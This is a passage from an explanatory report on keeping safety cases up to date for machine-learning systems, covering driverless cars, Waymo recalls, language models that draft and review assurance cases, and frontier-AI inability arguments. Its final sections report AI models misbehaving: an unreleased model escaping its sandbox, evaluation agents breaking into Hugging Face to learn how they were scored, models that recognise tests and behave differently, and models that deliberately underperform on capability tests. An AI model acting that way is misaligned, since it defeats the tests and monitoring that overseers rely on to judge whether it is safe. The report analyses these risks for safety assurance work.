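The researchers' example of the third level is a change from object detection to semantic segmentation. An object detector draws a box around each person, whereas a segmentation network labels every pixel as person, floor, shelf and so on. The two kinds of network make different errors, so the old argument does not cover those of the new network.

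The same change in the pedestrian detector would raise questions that no query can answer. G2 requires the detector to recognise 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians, but a segmentation network labels pixels instead of counting people. Somebody has to decide whether it has recognised a person if it labels 60% of their pixels correctly, or if it merges two people into one patch.

An engineer could avoid these questions by writing a short program that draws a box around each patch. The old test would then run again and might pass. Suppose the network often labels people's bodies but not their feet. Most of the boxes would still overlap the correct ones well enough to count, but a vehicle that judged distance by where a person's feet touched the road would place these people too far away and brake too late. The software would report a valid result, although nobody had argued that the test suited the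 new kind of network.

The researchers built a prototype that displays the argument, stores the evidence in a database and colours invalid items red. They demonstrated the concept on examples and recommend it particularly for early prototyping, when the design can still change. They did not report a trial in a working factory.

### What a program cannot judge

All these tools can detect old evidence, broken links and numbers outside their limits, but none can judge whether current evidence still supports the claim above it. The Eclipse Foundation acknowledges this and leaves human reviewers to decide whether each link is valid.

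People can turn some of their judgements into new checks. Once a reviewer has noticed the missed wheelchair users, the developer can add a rule that the detector must miss at most 1 per 1,000 in every group, and software will apply it to all later versions. But someone has to find the problem first, and the new rule may have its own weakness. Suppose version 5 misses none of the 400 wheelchair users. The software reports a pass, but a detector that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 would have a 67% chance of missing none of them either. Someone also has to realise that the check needs a minimum number of images.

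Writing more of the argument in formal logic does not remove the difficulty. ACME can translate a case into logic and use a proof checker to look for errors such as unsupported claims. The checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true of the vehicle. Wei and colleagues accept that a proof about a model of the system means little until someone has shown that the model matches the real system.

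The tools also create work for the people who make these judgements. If a new dataset makes 40 statements suspect, a hurried engineer could clear them all in a few minutes. The history would show the engineer's name and a date for each review, whether the reviews took minutes or a week. Some researchers hope that language models can do part of this reviewing.

Human judgement is easier to leave out when software also decides what to release. Some companies' pipelines (the programs that train, test and install a model) can include gates that block an update if evidence is missing or a score is too low. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of such mechanisms. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them under realistic production conditions. The mechanisms rarely connected warnings from a model in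 use with its records and the people responsible for it.

A gate can stop version 5 of the pedestrian detector if its test results are missing, but it will let through a version that passes an unsuitable test. The developer could therefore require a person's approval whenever the test set, the training method or the wording of a claim changes, even if every automatic check has passed.

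## How does operation show that a case is out of date?

Software that compares files can only find changes that somebody has recorded in a file. If people along the pedestrian vehicle's route start riding electric scooters, or a wet winter follows a dry one, every file hash in the safety case still matches. Evidence of such changes comes from vehicles on the road, and the developer has to decide in advance what to measure and how to respond.

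### Dynamic safety cases

In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed connecting safety cases to operational data in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. They wanted to keep recalculating how much confidence a case deserves, and to revise it before an accident instead of afterwards. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describes a cycle of four steps:

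1. Identify where the case is uncertain, and choose measurable quantities that represent the uncertainty.
2. Monitor those quantities in operation.
3. Analyse whether they have crossed their thresholds, and update the confidence in the claims that depend on them.
4. Respond by changing the system, the argument or both.

Rules written in advance connect the last two steps. In one example, the argument assumes that traffic density is below a limit. If the density reaches that limit, software removes the branches that depend on the assumption. In another, software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold. The second rule is easier to defend because, after a branch is deleted, somebody still has to decide whether the system can keep running without that support for the claim above.

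Habli leaves open how to choose the most important uncertainties and how to combine confidence across connected claims. A decade after the proposal, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* still describes practical applications as scarce and presents one for robots that work beside people.

### Measurements that can contradict a claim

The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 are a simpler version of the same idea. Each consists of a measurement, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) concludes that a metric that lacks a threshold or a claim is not a safety performance indicator.

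Average precision, for example, is an ordinary performance metric. If the pedestrian detector's score falls from 62 to 60, engineers know it does worse on the test, but not whether any claim is now false. The share of pedestrians it recognises too late becomes a safety performance indicator once the developer sets a limit on that share and attaches it to the claim about recognition (G2).

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, are meant to warn of harm before it happens. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600. Under the standard, a breached threshold also counts as a violation of the associated claim, but a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the limit.

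### One indicator for the pedestrian detector

G2 allows the detector to miss at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and version 4 missed 0.5 per 1,000 in tests. Suppose a program measures the rate on the road by working backwards through each recording from the moment the detector or the separate radar noticed a person. The program counts a miss if the person was visible at 25 metres but the detector had not yet recognised them, and reviewers check the doubtful cases.

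Suppose each vehicle meets one pedestrian per kilometre. The developer counts missed pedestrians in each block of 10,000 kilometres. Ten misses in a block trigger a warning, and 16 count as a breach. The table shows how likely the detector is to reach each threshold, assuming that misses are independent.

| True misses per 1,000 pedestrians | Chance of a warning (10 misses) | Chance of a breach (16 misses) |
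|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in the tests | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 1, the limit | 54% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 43% |
| 2 | Over 99% | 84% |

Sixteen misses are good evidence that the claim is false, because a detector at its limit would seldom produce so many. But a detector that misses 1.5 per 1,000 would probably stay below 16. The developer would need 30,000 kilometres and a threshold of 40 misses to have a 79% chance of detecting this. The warning comes sooner because it checks whether the detector is doing worse than it did in the tests, rather than whether it has exceeded the limit.

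One vehicle that drives 100 kilometres a day takes 100 days to complete a block, while a fleet of 50 such vehicles takes two. UL 4600 requires developers to link indicator data to the version that produced them, so the count restarts at zero with each new model. With monthly retraining, the single vehicle would never complete a block. The fleet, however, will have about six false warnings a year even if version 4 performs as well as it did in the tests.

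After a warning, the operator could lower the maximum speed from 30 to 20 km/h, which leaves more room to stop, while engineers study the recordings. After a breach, the operator takes version 4 out of use, and the engineers mark G2 as false and trace the effects through the case. They can act at the sixteenth miss, even if the block is half finished. Some events, such as a failure to recognise a person directly in front of the vehicle, require action without any statistics.

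### Comparing the design with what happens

Jaradat's contracts can supply such thresholds because they record how far a component's failure rate can rise before the system exceeds its limit. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) describes an algorithm that compares the failure rate observed in operation with the highest rate the contract allows. If the observed rate is higher, the contract shows which part of the safety case needs attention. Sensitivity analysis also helps engineers choose what to monitor, since monitoring everything would cost too much.

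A contract's threshold can be far above the estimate it is meant to check. In the aircraft brakes example, the real failure probability of one channel's electronics could be hundreds of times the estimate before it triggered the contract's alarm. The safety case would then contain a badly wrong number, and much of the margin for other changes would be gone. A second threshold near the estimate would reveal this earlier.

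Jaradat tried the technique in a case study of an automated guided vehicle and left industrial validation to future work. If engineers extended the technique from failure rates to timing, it would suit the claim about the pedestrian detector's delay (G3), because the vehicle's own clock can measure the delay in operation.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, go further and recalculate confidence in a claim as data arrive. Their example is a detector of traffic cones, which found 95.66% of the cones in its design-time test. In a driving simulator, software examines ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. With r frames that pass and s violations, the software calculates

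belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Ten passes give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The software then combines these values with the earlier confidence in the claim. Passes raise confidence gradually, while a violation lowers it at once. The researchers chose this asymmetry for safety. They state that it departs from standard Bayesian updating, so the result can't be read as the probability that the claim is true.

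The example also shows how an indicator can measure the wrong thing. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never register a violation, so confidence in it would rise even though it was performing far worse than in the test. Frames with no cones also count as passes, so confidence rises even when there is nothing to detect. A threshold that suits an emergency alarm may therefore be useless for confirming a claim about average performance.

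### Waymo's releases and recalls

Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, uses twelve criteria to decide whether a system is ready to deploy, and presents them as a model for the industry (Waymo, 2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets them out as guidelines for approving a deployment. According to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), each criterion also contributes to a broader safety case.

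The company's recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, show in more detail what happens after approval. They describe changes to the software and its permitted use but not to the text of the safety case, so the effect on the safety case's argument has to be inferred.

**School buses.** A long-standing feature of Waymo's cars kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. The feature then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, so they drove on while its stop arm was still out. The new predictions had made the old feature dangerous, much as the new depth model made the detectors perform worse in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

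NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known incident to 22 September, when field monitoring identified it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such incidents found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule, and by 17 November all affected cars had it. The Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. There were no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 citations. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that school officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least five more violations after the update. If they were right, Waymo also needed to re-examine the claim that the update had solved the problem.

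On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. That day, Waymo stopped its cars from operating in additional conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as a change to the "approved scope of operation", made through weather controls and maps while engineers developed a final remedy. In a safety case, this would narrow a context element without changing the model.

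**Closed freeway lanes.** Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

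The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The company said none caused a collision or injury. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) confirms that a new recall followed within days. At the end of November, the company still had no final remedy.

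In April, in May and again after the June update, operation therefore contradicted the claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes. Nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly, so the counts do not show whether the update made the errors rarer. But the errors after the update show that "the repair works" is also a claim, and that the developer needs an indicator for it before restoring the old operating conditions.

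### What the vehicles do not report

Waymo could recognise these errors afterwards because a stop arm or a closed lane makes it fairly clear what the car should have done. Other errors go unrecorded. If the pedestrian detector and the radar both miss someone on the pavement, the program that counts misses has no detection to trace back from. Herd and Heinemann avoided this problem by using a simulator, where the position of every cone is known.

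Developers can instead monitor conditions that the vehicle can measure reliably. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) expresses reliability as the probability of misclassifying a random input. This probability depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs, and the paper suggests monitoring the key quantities continuously. Version 3 of the pedestrian detector, which did much worse in the rain, would reach its limit once about 7.9% of encounters happened in the rain. The vehicle can count rainy encounters even when there is no way to check whether it missed anyone. But this indicator relies on the miss rates from the tests, so it will not show whether the detector has become worse in the rain.

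Rare harms show up late in operating data. Suppose a safety case claims at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles, but the true rate is ten times as high. The fleet will still drive 10 million miles on average before the first fatal crash. Leading indicators are supposed to warn developers earlier, but it is also an assumption that they predict accidents. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* therefore proposes meta-indicators, which monitor the other indicators. If a loss occurs without a warning from any lower-level indicator, the developer knows that the set of indicators is inadequate.

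Another meta-indicator detects overload by checking whether new violations arrive before engineers have analysed the earlier ones. Engineers could fall behind quickly. The fleet of 50 meets 5,000 pedestrians a day. If the program flags 1% of these encounters as doubtful and each takes five minutes to check, one indicator requires about four hours of work a day, and ten would occupy five people full-time. Developers therefore cannot attach an indicator to every claim in a large case. Habli notes that accidents are rarely total surprises because the information usually exists, but it is hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority.

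### Continuous updates or scheduled reviews?

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, summarise the traditional view that arguments should not change often. On this view, an argument that needs changing after the system enters service was invalid from the start. That is too harsh when the argument relied on an assumption that was true when it was written but no longer is, such as how often it rains. Frequent changes do cause a problem, though, because a reviewer who approved the argument in March may not recognise it in June.

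Developers can reduce this work by updating the numbers more often than the argument. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses measurements to revise the estimated operational risk, and defines when the measurements are consistent with the argument. Engineers could then leave the argument alone until the measurements conflict with it. Transfer assurance similarly uses monitors to decide when a model needs attention.

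Herd and Heinemann suggest that fleet operators monitor the data as they arrive, while regulators and auditors may prefer periodic summaries with a record of each decision. They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, so that operators do not keep switching between responses. Waiting is reasonable before retraining a model, but too slow for a hazard such as a flooded road.

The school bus problem was fixed less than two months after the first known incident, so an annual review would probably not have caught it in time. This favours continuous monitoring, with restrictions agreed in advance that operators can impose within hours. Revising the safety argument takes longer, because people have to find the cause and judge whether the repair is adequate.

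Scheduled reviews are better suited to checking assumptions that nobody measures and finding problems spread across several alerts. In the freeway example, each group of incidents led to its own repair. A reviewer who considered all the incidents together could ask whether the cars had more general difficulty with temporary road layouts, and whether the safety case should permit freeway driving at all until someone had tested that.

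## Can language models write and repair assurance cases?

When evidence from operation contradicts a claim, people still have to find and rewrite the other parts of the case that depend on it. Most of a case is ordinary prose, which a language model can read without the links and formulas that other tools need. Researchers have tried using language models to draft cases, find defeaters, review cases and update them after a change. Most of this work is on drafting and finding defeaters, but a developer who retrains a model every month mainly needs help with updating.

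The first experiments, in 2023 and 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Later studies tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Zambou Zambou (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments*, fine-tuned the much smaller Llama-3-8B to write GSN cases. All these models are far behind the best models of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. The problems with how researchers measured success, however, do not depend on the model.

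### Drafting a case

An argument pattern suits a language model because the structure is fixed and the model only has to fill in the blanks. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo generated cases from patterns that the researchers had written as logical rules. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (2025), Odu, Belle and Wang applied this approach to the component of Baidu's self-driving system that predicts the paths of other road users. A hand-written case for this component, which a later study adapted, has only 38 elements. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner report in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2025) that Odu's group found its generated cases relatively good, but not good enough to certify critical systems without human involvement.

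One difficulty is the structure of the argument. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared 217 cases written by GPT-4o in two earlier studies with the seven human-written originals. It scored how well the links between boxes matched, counting both missing and wrong links, with 1 as a perfect match. The cases from one study scored 0.18 and those from the other 0.50. Engineers follow these links to trace a change, so wrong links would lead them to the wrong claims. But the earlier studies had published only the text of the boxes, and GPT-4o added the links afterwards, so that step may partly explain the low scores.

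Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that GPT-4o reproduces content more reliably than structure, because 99% of the human-written boxes in one study and 75% in the other had a counterpart in its output. But their formula sets no minimum similarity for a match, and the average similarity between the texts was only about 0.04 and 0.11 on a scale up to 1. The high percentages may therefore mainly reflect that GPT-4o wrote enough boxes to pair with the human-written ones.

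The most realistic drafting study concerns a commercial wildfire monitor with a camera and environmental sensors. The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires its small manufacturer to document the product's security. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-Coder-30B as an agent that searched the company's documents and wrote 70 cases covering seven requirements. Of the 356 items of evidence, 307 cited a document or other source. The other 49 did not, which may indicate gaps in the company's records.

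A claim can cite a document that does not support it. To check for this, the researchers trained a second, smaller model on the generated cases to judge whether one statement supports another. It was correct on 88% of 24 pairs of statements from an independent auditor's records. But the product's owner, who is also a co-author, examined a sample of the model's judgements and confirmed only 42% as technically correct. The study does not explain the difference.

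### Finding defeaters

Asking a model for reasons to doubt a case, called defeaters, seems safer than asking it to write one. Viger (2025) argues in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* that an invented defeater creates false doubt, which wastes time, whereas an invented argument creates false confidence. In a study, eight practitioners added about 32% of the model's defeaters to their cases. Reviewers judged only about 5% of the defeaters they assessed to be nonsense beyond repair. People and the model each found some defeaters that the other missed, so Viger recommends that engineers make their own first attempt before using the model.

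At that rate, an engineer has to read about 94 defeaters to get 30 worth keeping. Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate this selection. They used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for two cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the Large Hadron Collider. Two people had given each defeater 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it described the problem, and another 0, 1 or 2 for how well it explained why the problem mattered.

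The two people often disagreed. For the explanations in the cruise control case, they gave the same rating to 42 of 75 defeaters, no more than expected by chance. A program trained on their ratings therefore has no consistent standard to learn.

The automatic rater's reported score, 0.84 out of 1, looks high because of how the researchers calculated it. The test used mainly defeaters on which the two people had disagreed, and the overall score appears to count a rating as correct if it matched either person's. Nearly all the human ratings were 1 or 2, so almost any answer would match one of them. Against each person separately, the rater scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top mark in 169 of 184 ratings, while the two people gave it in 102 and 125. An engineer using it as a filter would still have to do most of the sorting.

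### Reviewing a case

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four GSN cases. The cases had between 24 and 76 elements and covered a lane management system, Baidu Apollo's path predictor, a pump for pain medication and a messaging server. Each model checked whether the argument was comprehensible, correctly constructed, fully expressed and convincing. The study used three ways of prompting and ran each one five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

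One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5. DeepSeek-R1 did best when its instructions included step-by-step guidance and a worked example. Its reviews were then informative (averaging about 1.2) and mostly coherent (1.9), but only moderately useful to someone who had to improve the case (2.7).

The models also missed simple faults. In the pump's case, two goals had the label G3. The goal about giving too much medication had nothing beneath it, and the goal about giving too little had supporting evidence, but Gemini reported that both lacked support. None of the models consistently found all the duplicate labels or all the unsupported goals. A short conventional program can find both kinds of fault reliably, so it is better suited to this task than a language model.

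The models' overall scores for the cases were similar, but their individual scores agreed about as often as chance would predict. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of faults in each case, so they could not calculate what share the models missed. The models also were not given the documents behind the diagrams. A model given only "Test results for model version 3 on dataset version 5" cannot detect that the dataset contains hardly any wheelchair users.

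### Updating a case after a change

Very little work addresses using language models to update assurance cases. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, 14 of which concerned assurance cases or defeaters. They found that most existing studies use a fixed description of the system.

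*Supporting Change Impact Assessment with LLMs* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) is a two-page proposal in which an engineer describes a change, a language model lists the affected boxes with reasons, and the engineer revises them. By May 2025, Viger had reported success only for narrow changes, such as correcting typographical errors or replacing one argument pattern with another throughout a case. A developer who retrains a detector has the much harder task of finding out which claims have lost their support.

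Results are more encouraging for a related task, finding the requirements that a change affects. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) describes a tool that found 93.3% of these requirements in a benchmark and 95.8% in an industrial dataset, and the engineer had to review only 2.1% to 8.5% of all the requirements. But this task is easier than judging whether a test result still supports a claim.

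A model may also misidentify the change itself. *LOGIC* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 168 scenarios from aircraft electrical systems in which several changes happen at once. For example, an engineer asks about a reassigned connector pin while colleagues are altering a wire and replacing equipment. A conventional program lists the differences between the two versions of the design, and the model has to pick the change the engineer means, or decline to answer if the request is ambiguous.

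Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a way to keep generated text in medical-device documentation up to date. Each statement comes with its sources, their versions, its assumptions and a record of who accepted it and why. If engineers change the software that detects a blocked tube in a drug pump, for example, the system retrieves the statements linked to that software, along with old tests and complaints. A language model might then suggest that the new threshold could delay the alarm, and an expert would accept, correct or reject the suggestion. The researchers have not yet tested this framework but plan to.

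A fair test of updating would start with a real change and a list, agreed on by experts, of the boxes it affects. It should measure how many affected boxes a method misses, how many false alarms it raises and how much time reviewers spend. In the invented example below, a change affects 20 of the 500 boxes in a case, and checking each box takes five minutes.

| Measure | Tracing by rules | Language model |
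|---|---|---|
| Boxes flagged | 140 | 45 |
| Affected boxes missed | 0 | 1 |
| False alarms | 120 | 26 |
| Reviewer time | 11 hours 40 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes |

The language model finds 95% of the affected boxes and saves nearly eight hours. But if it misses one box at each monthly retraining, the case could contain 12 overlooked problems after a year. Some misses also matter more than others, because a false assumption near the top can undermine dozens of claims. Kokaly and colleagues' algorithm misses no affected element, so it is a better baseline than unaided work. An engineer could also combine the methods, using the rules to select the boxes and the model to order them for review. The model's mistakes would then delay a check instead of preventing it, if the engineer eventually checked every box.

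Repairing the case needs a separate test from finding the boxes. Suppose version 5 of the pedestrian detector takes 0.3 seconds to report a pedestrian, while the claim allows 0.2. A model that has to make the case consistent can simply change 0.2 to 0.3. That change is acceptable in the earlier stopping-distance example only because an engineer calculated that the vehicle could still stop in time. Researchers should therefore also test models on changes for which the correct response is to leave the claim unsupported and keep the old version in use.

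### NASA's objections and the replies

The most thorough criticism is *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center. They found 14 works on the subject, eight of which described a study of whether the method worked, and concluded that none of these studies had shown that it did.

Some studies tested models' knowledge of notations such as GSN, but the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce a human-written argument or its defeaters. The originals had been published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had seen. Most of the originals were also small academic examples that leave out much of what a real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman add that matching a published example proves little unless the example is good.

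Graydon and Lehman also doubt that language models would save as much effort as promised. Most of the effort in writing a safety case goes into working out why the system is safe, and a model that produces the text mainly saves typing. People would still have to supervise the model, which is a different task from writing, and nobody knows how well they do it. With the writing automated, they might even skip the thinking. Graydon and Lehman want experiments that measure how well people and the model perform together, and compare this with simpler aids such as a checklist of common defeaters.

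Later work answers some of these objections. The wildfire monitor's documents were confidential, so Qwen3-Coder-30B could hardly have memorised a published case for it. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) proposes tying generated arguments to evidence to reduce the risk of invented support. The practitioners in Viger's study kept a third of the defeaters, which suggests that some were useful, although the study did not compare the model with a checklist. Models have improved greatly since the studies that NASA examined, so objections about their ability are weaker now. The objection about supervision may be stronger, because people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare and the text is otherwise good.

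*Culture Clashes*, an analysis of the use of language models in safety-critical engineering, warns against rejecting them without good reason as well as relying on them too much. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, expects the burden of proof to shift, so that engineers who now have to justify using AI may in future have to justify not using it. However, Bloomfield also suggests that people sometimes produce good cases because they struggle to write them. For example, an engineer who cannot explain why the test images resemble the operating area may go and look at the images, but may never do so if a model immediately supplies a plausible explanation.

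### More text with the same evidence

The time it took to write each claim used to limit the length of a case. A language model can write claims with almost no human effort, but reviewers still have to read them. Suppose a developer asks a model to strengthen the claim that the pedestrian detector recognises people (G2). The model adds 30 boxes about labels, lighting, unusual clothing and so on, all citing the test report already in the case (Sn1). The argument looks more thorough, although the developer has tested no new images. At two minutes per box, a reviewer needs another hour to read the additions.

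Common quality measures would not reveal this. For example, the share of evidence items with citations rises because every new item has one. In the wildfire study, the 307 citations led to only 42 distinct sources, partly because the agent wrote roughly ten cases for each requirement. A reviewer could instead ask how many independent tests support the claim, and what each new box would lead someone to do if it were false.

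Generated defeaters can have the same effect. A model can produce hundreds of minor doubts with convincing answers, which makes the "defeater hacking" that Gohar and colleagues warn about much easier. This weakens Viger's argument that invented defeaters cause only false doubt.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose that their framework should not count as successful if it only identifies more hazards without improving the quality of review or the support from sources. A developer could apply a similar test to updates by requiring each new claim to come with new evidence or replace an old claim. Engineers sometimes have to add a missing assumption, so the rule would need exceptions, each with a stated reason.

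### When a model assesses a similar model

A developer might use a second language model to check the first one's work. As with the pedestrian detector and its radar monitor, this helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and models that learned from similar text may overlook the same boxes. The developer can test for this by giving the second model the cases that the first got wrong.

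The wildfire study shows a risk in using one model to confirm another's reliability. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B to repeat the product owner's assessment, partly to guard against bias, since the owner was a co-author. In one comparison, the owner accepted 50% of one small model's judgements and 17% of the other's. Qwen accepted 11% and 39%, reversing the ranking. The samples were small, but an automatic judge that disagrees so much with the expert cannot show that the expert was unbiased.

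The problem is more serious when the case is about a language model. Suppose a case claims that the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test, and a closely related model reviews the evidence. If the reviewer has the same tendency, it may review evidence carefully when the developer tests it and less carefully afterwards. The review then depends on the property that the case is supposed to establish. GSN forbids such loops, but this one would not appear in the diagram unless the author recorded which model had reviewed the evidence.

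## How do developers of frontier models keep their safety arguments current?

Making a frontier model more capable can undermine its safety case, unlike making a pedestrian detector more accurate, which strengthens its case. This is because developers have often argued that a frontier model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm. The UK's AI Security Institute calls this an inability argument. It is relatively simple to write, but it becomes harder to defend with each more capable model.

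### How an inability argument works and fails

The institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a worked example for cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). It uses the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, and its main claim is that a model lacks the abilities that would create an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer supports this claim in four steps:

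1. Describe the ways someone could use the model to cause harm, known as risk models.
2. For each risk model, choose proxy tasks, which are exercises that test the abilities involved.
3. Define the conditions of the test, such as which tools the model has.
4. Connect the results to the claim about each risk model.

Suppose a developer chooses 40 exercises and argues that a model solving fewer than 10 could give an unskilled attacker little help. Version 1 solves 4, so the argument holds, but version 2 solves 13. The risk models, exercises and test conditions are still suitable, and the results are for the right version, but those results contradict the claim. The developer could try to show that the limit of 10 was too strict. Otherwise the case needs a different argument, such as that safeguards would prevent the harm.

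An inability argument can also fail when the model stays the same, because users may get better results from it than the testers did. If a model solves an exercise on 5% of attempts, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic (2026), in a public log of changes to its safety policy, reports that it reviewed its own practice in 2024 and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason in writing first. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

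An earlier version of the policy called for a safety buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In the same review, Anthropic said that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. Without a known buffer, a developer may not learn that an inability claim is false until it has trained a model that disproves it.

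### When the model is no longer too weak

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities. "Critical" is the higher of two levels in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Preliminary evidence is enough to make an inability argument unreliable, even though it does not show that a model is dangerous.

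Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI slowed its training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it was running. OpenAI responded by strengthening its monitoring, alignment work and security. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying that it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, and OpenAI was also rewriting its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was therefore changing the model, the safeguards and the policy at the same time.

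Anthropic began to move away from an inability argument before that argument had failed. Its policy in force in early February 2026 required a case showing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals for any model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to require this, but wrote that ruling out this level of capability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it wanted. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model would carry out sabotage. If the judgement about the model's abilities proved wrong, part of the replacement argument would already exist.

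Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now describes the same transition in its recommendations for the industry. An argument that AI systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage may at first be simple and rely mainly on their limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably also need monitoring, restrictions on the systems' access, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Such an argument has more parts that can go out of date. For example, a new office tool that gives the model access to more files could invalidate a claim about its access while hardly affecting one about its abilities.

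### Tests that the model recognises

All these arguments rely on tests, and a test is informative only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Anthropic does not guarantee that it will always meet its own standard on sabotage, and one reason it gives is that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. In its guidelines, OpenAI already asks training teams to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

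In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The break-in was partly a response to being evaluated, so it is an uncertain guide to how the agents would behave in ordinary work.

In an invented example, a developer gives a model 3,000 tasks in which it could hide a mistake from the user, and it never does. If every task counts as evidence, the developer can be 95% confident that the model hides mistakes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. Researchers then discover that the model recognised 2,700 of the tasks as tests. With only the other 300 as evidence, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. Even this may be too optimistic, because the tasks that looked like ordinary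 work may also have given the model the least reason to hide a mistake.

No file has changed, so software will not flag the problem. Capability tests are also affected, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly and appear too weak to be dangerous.

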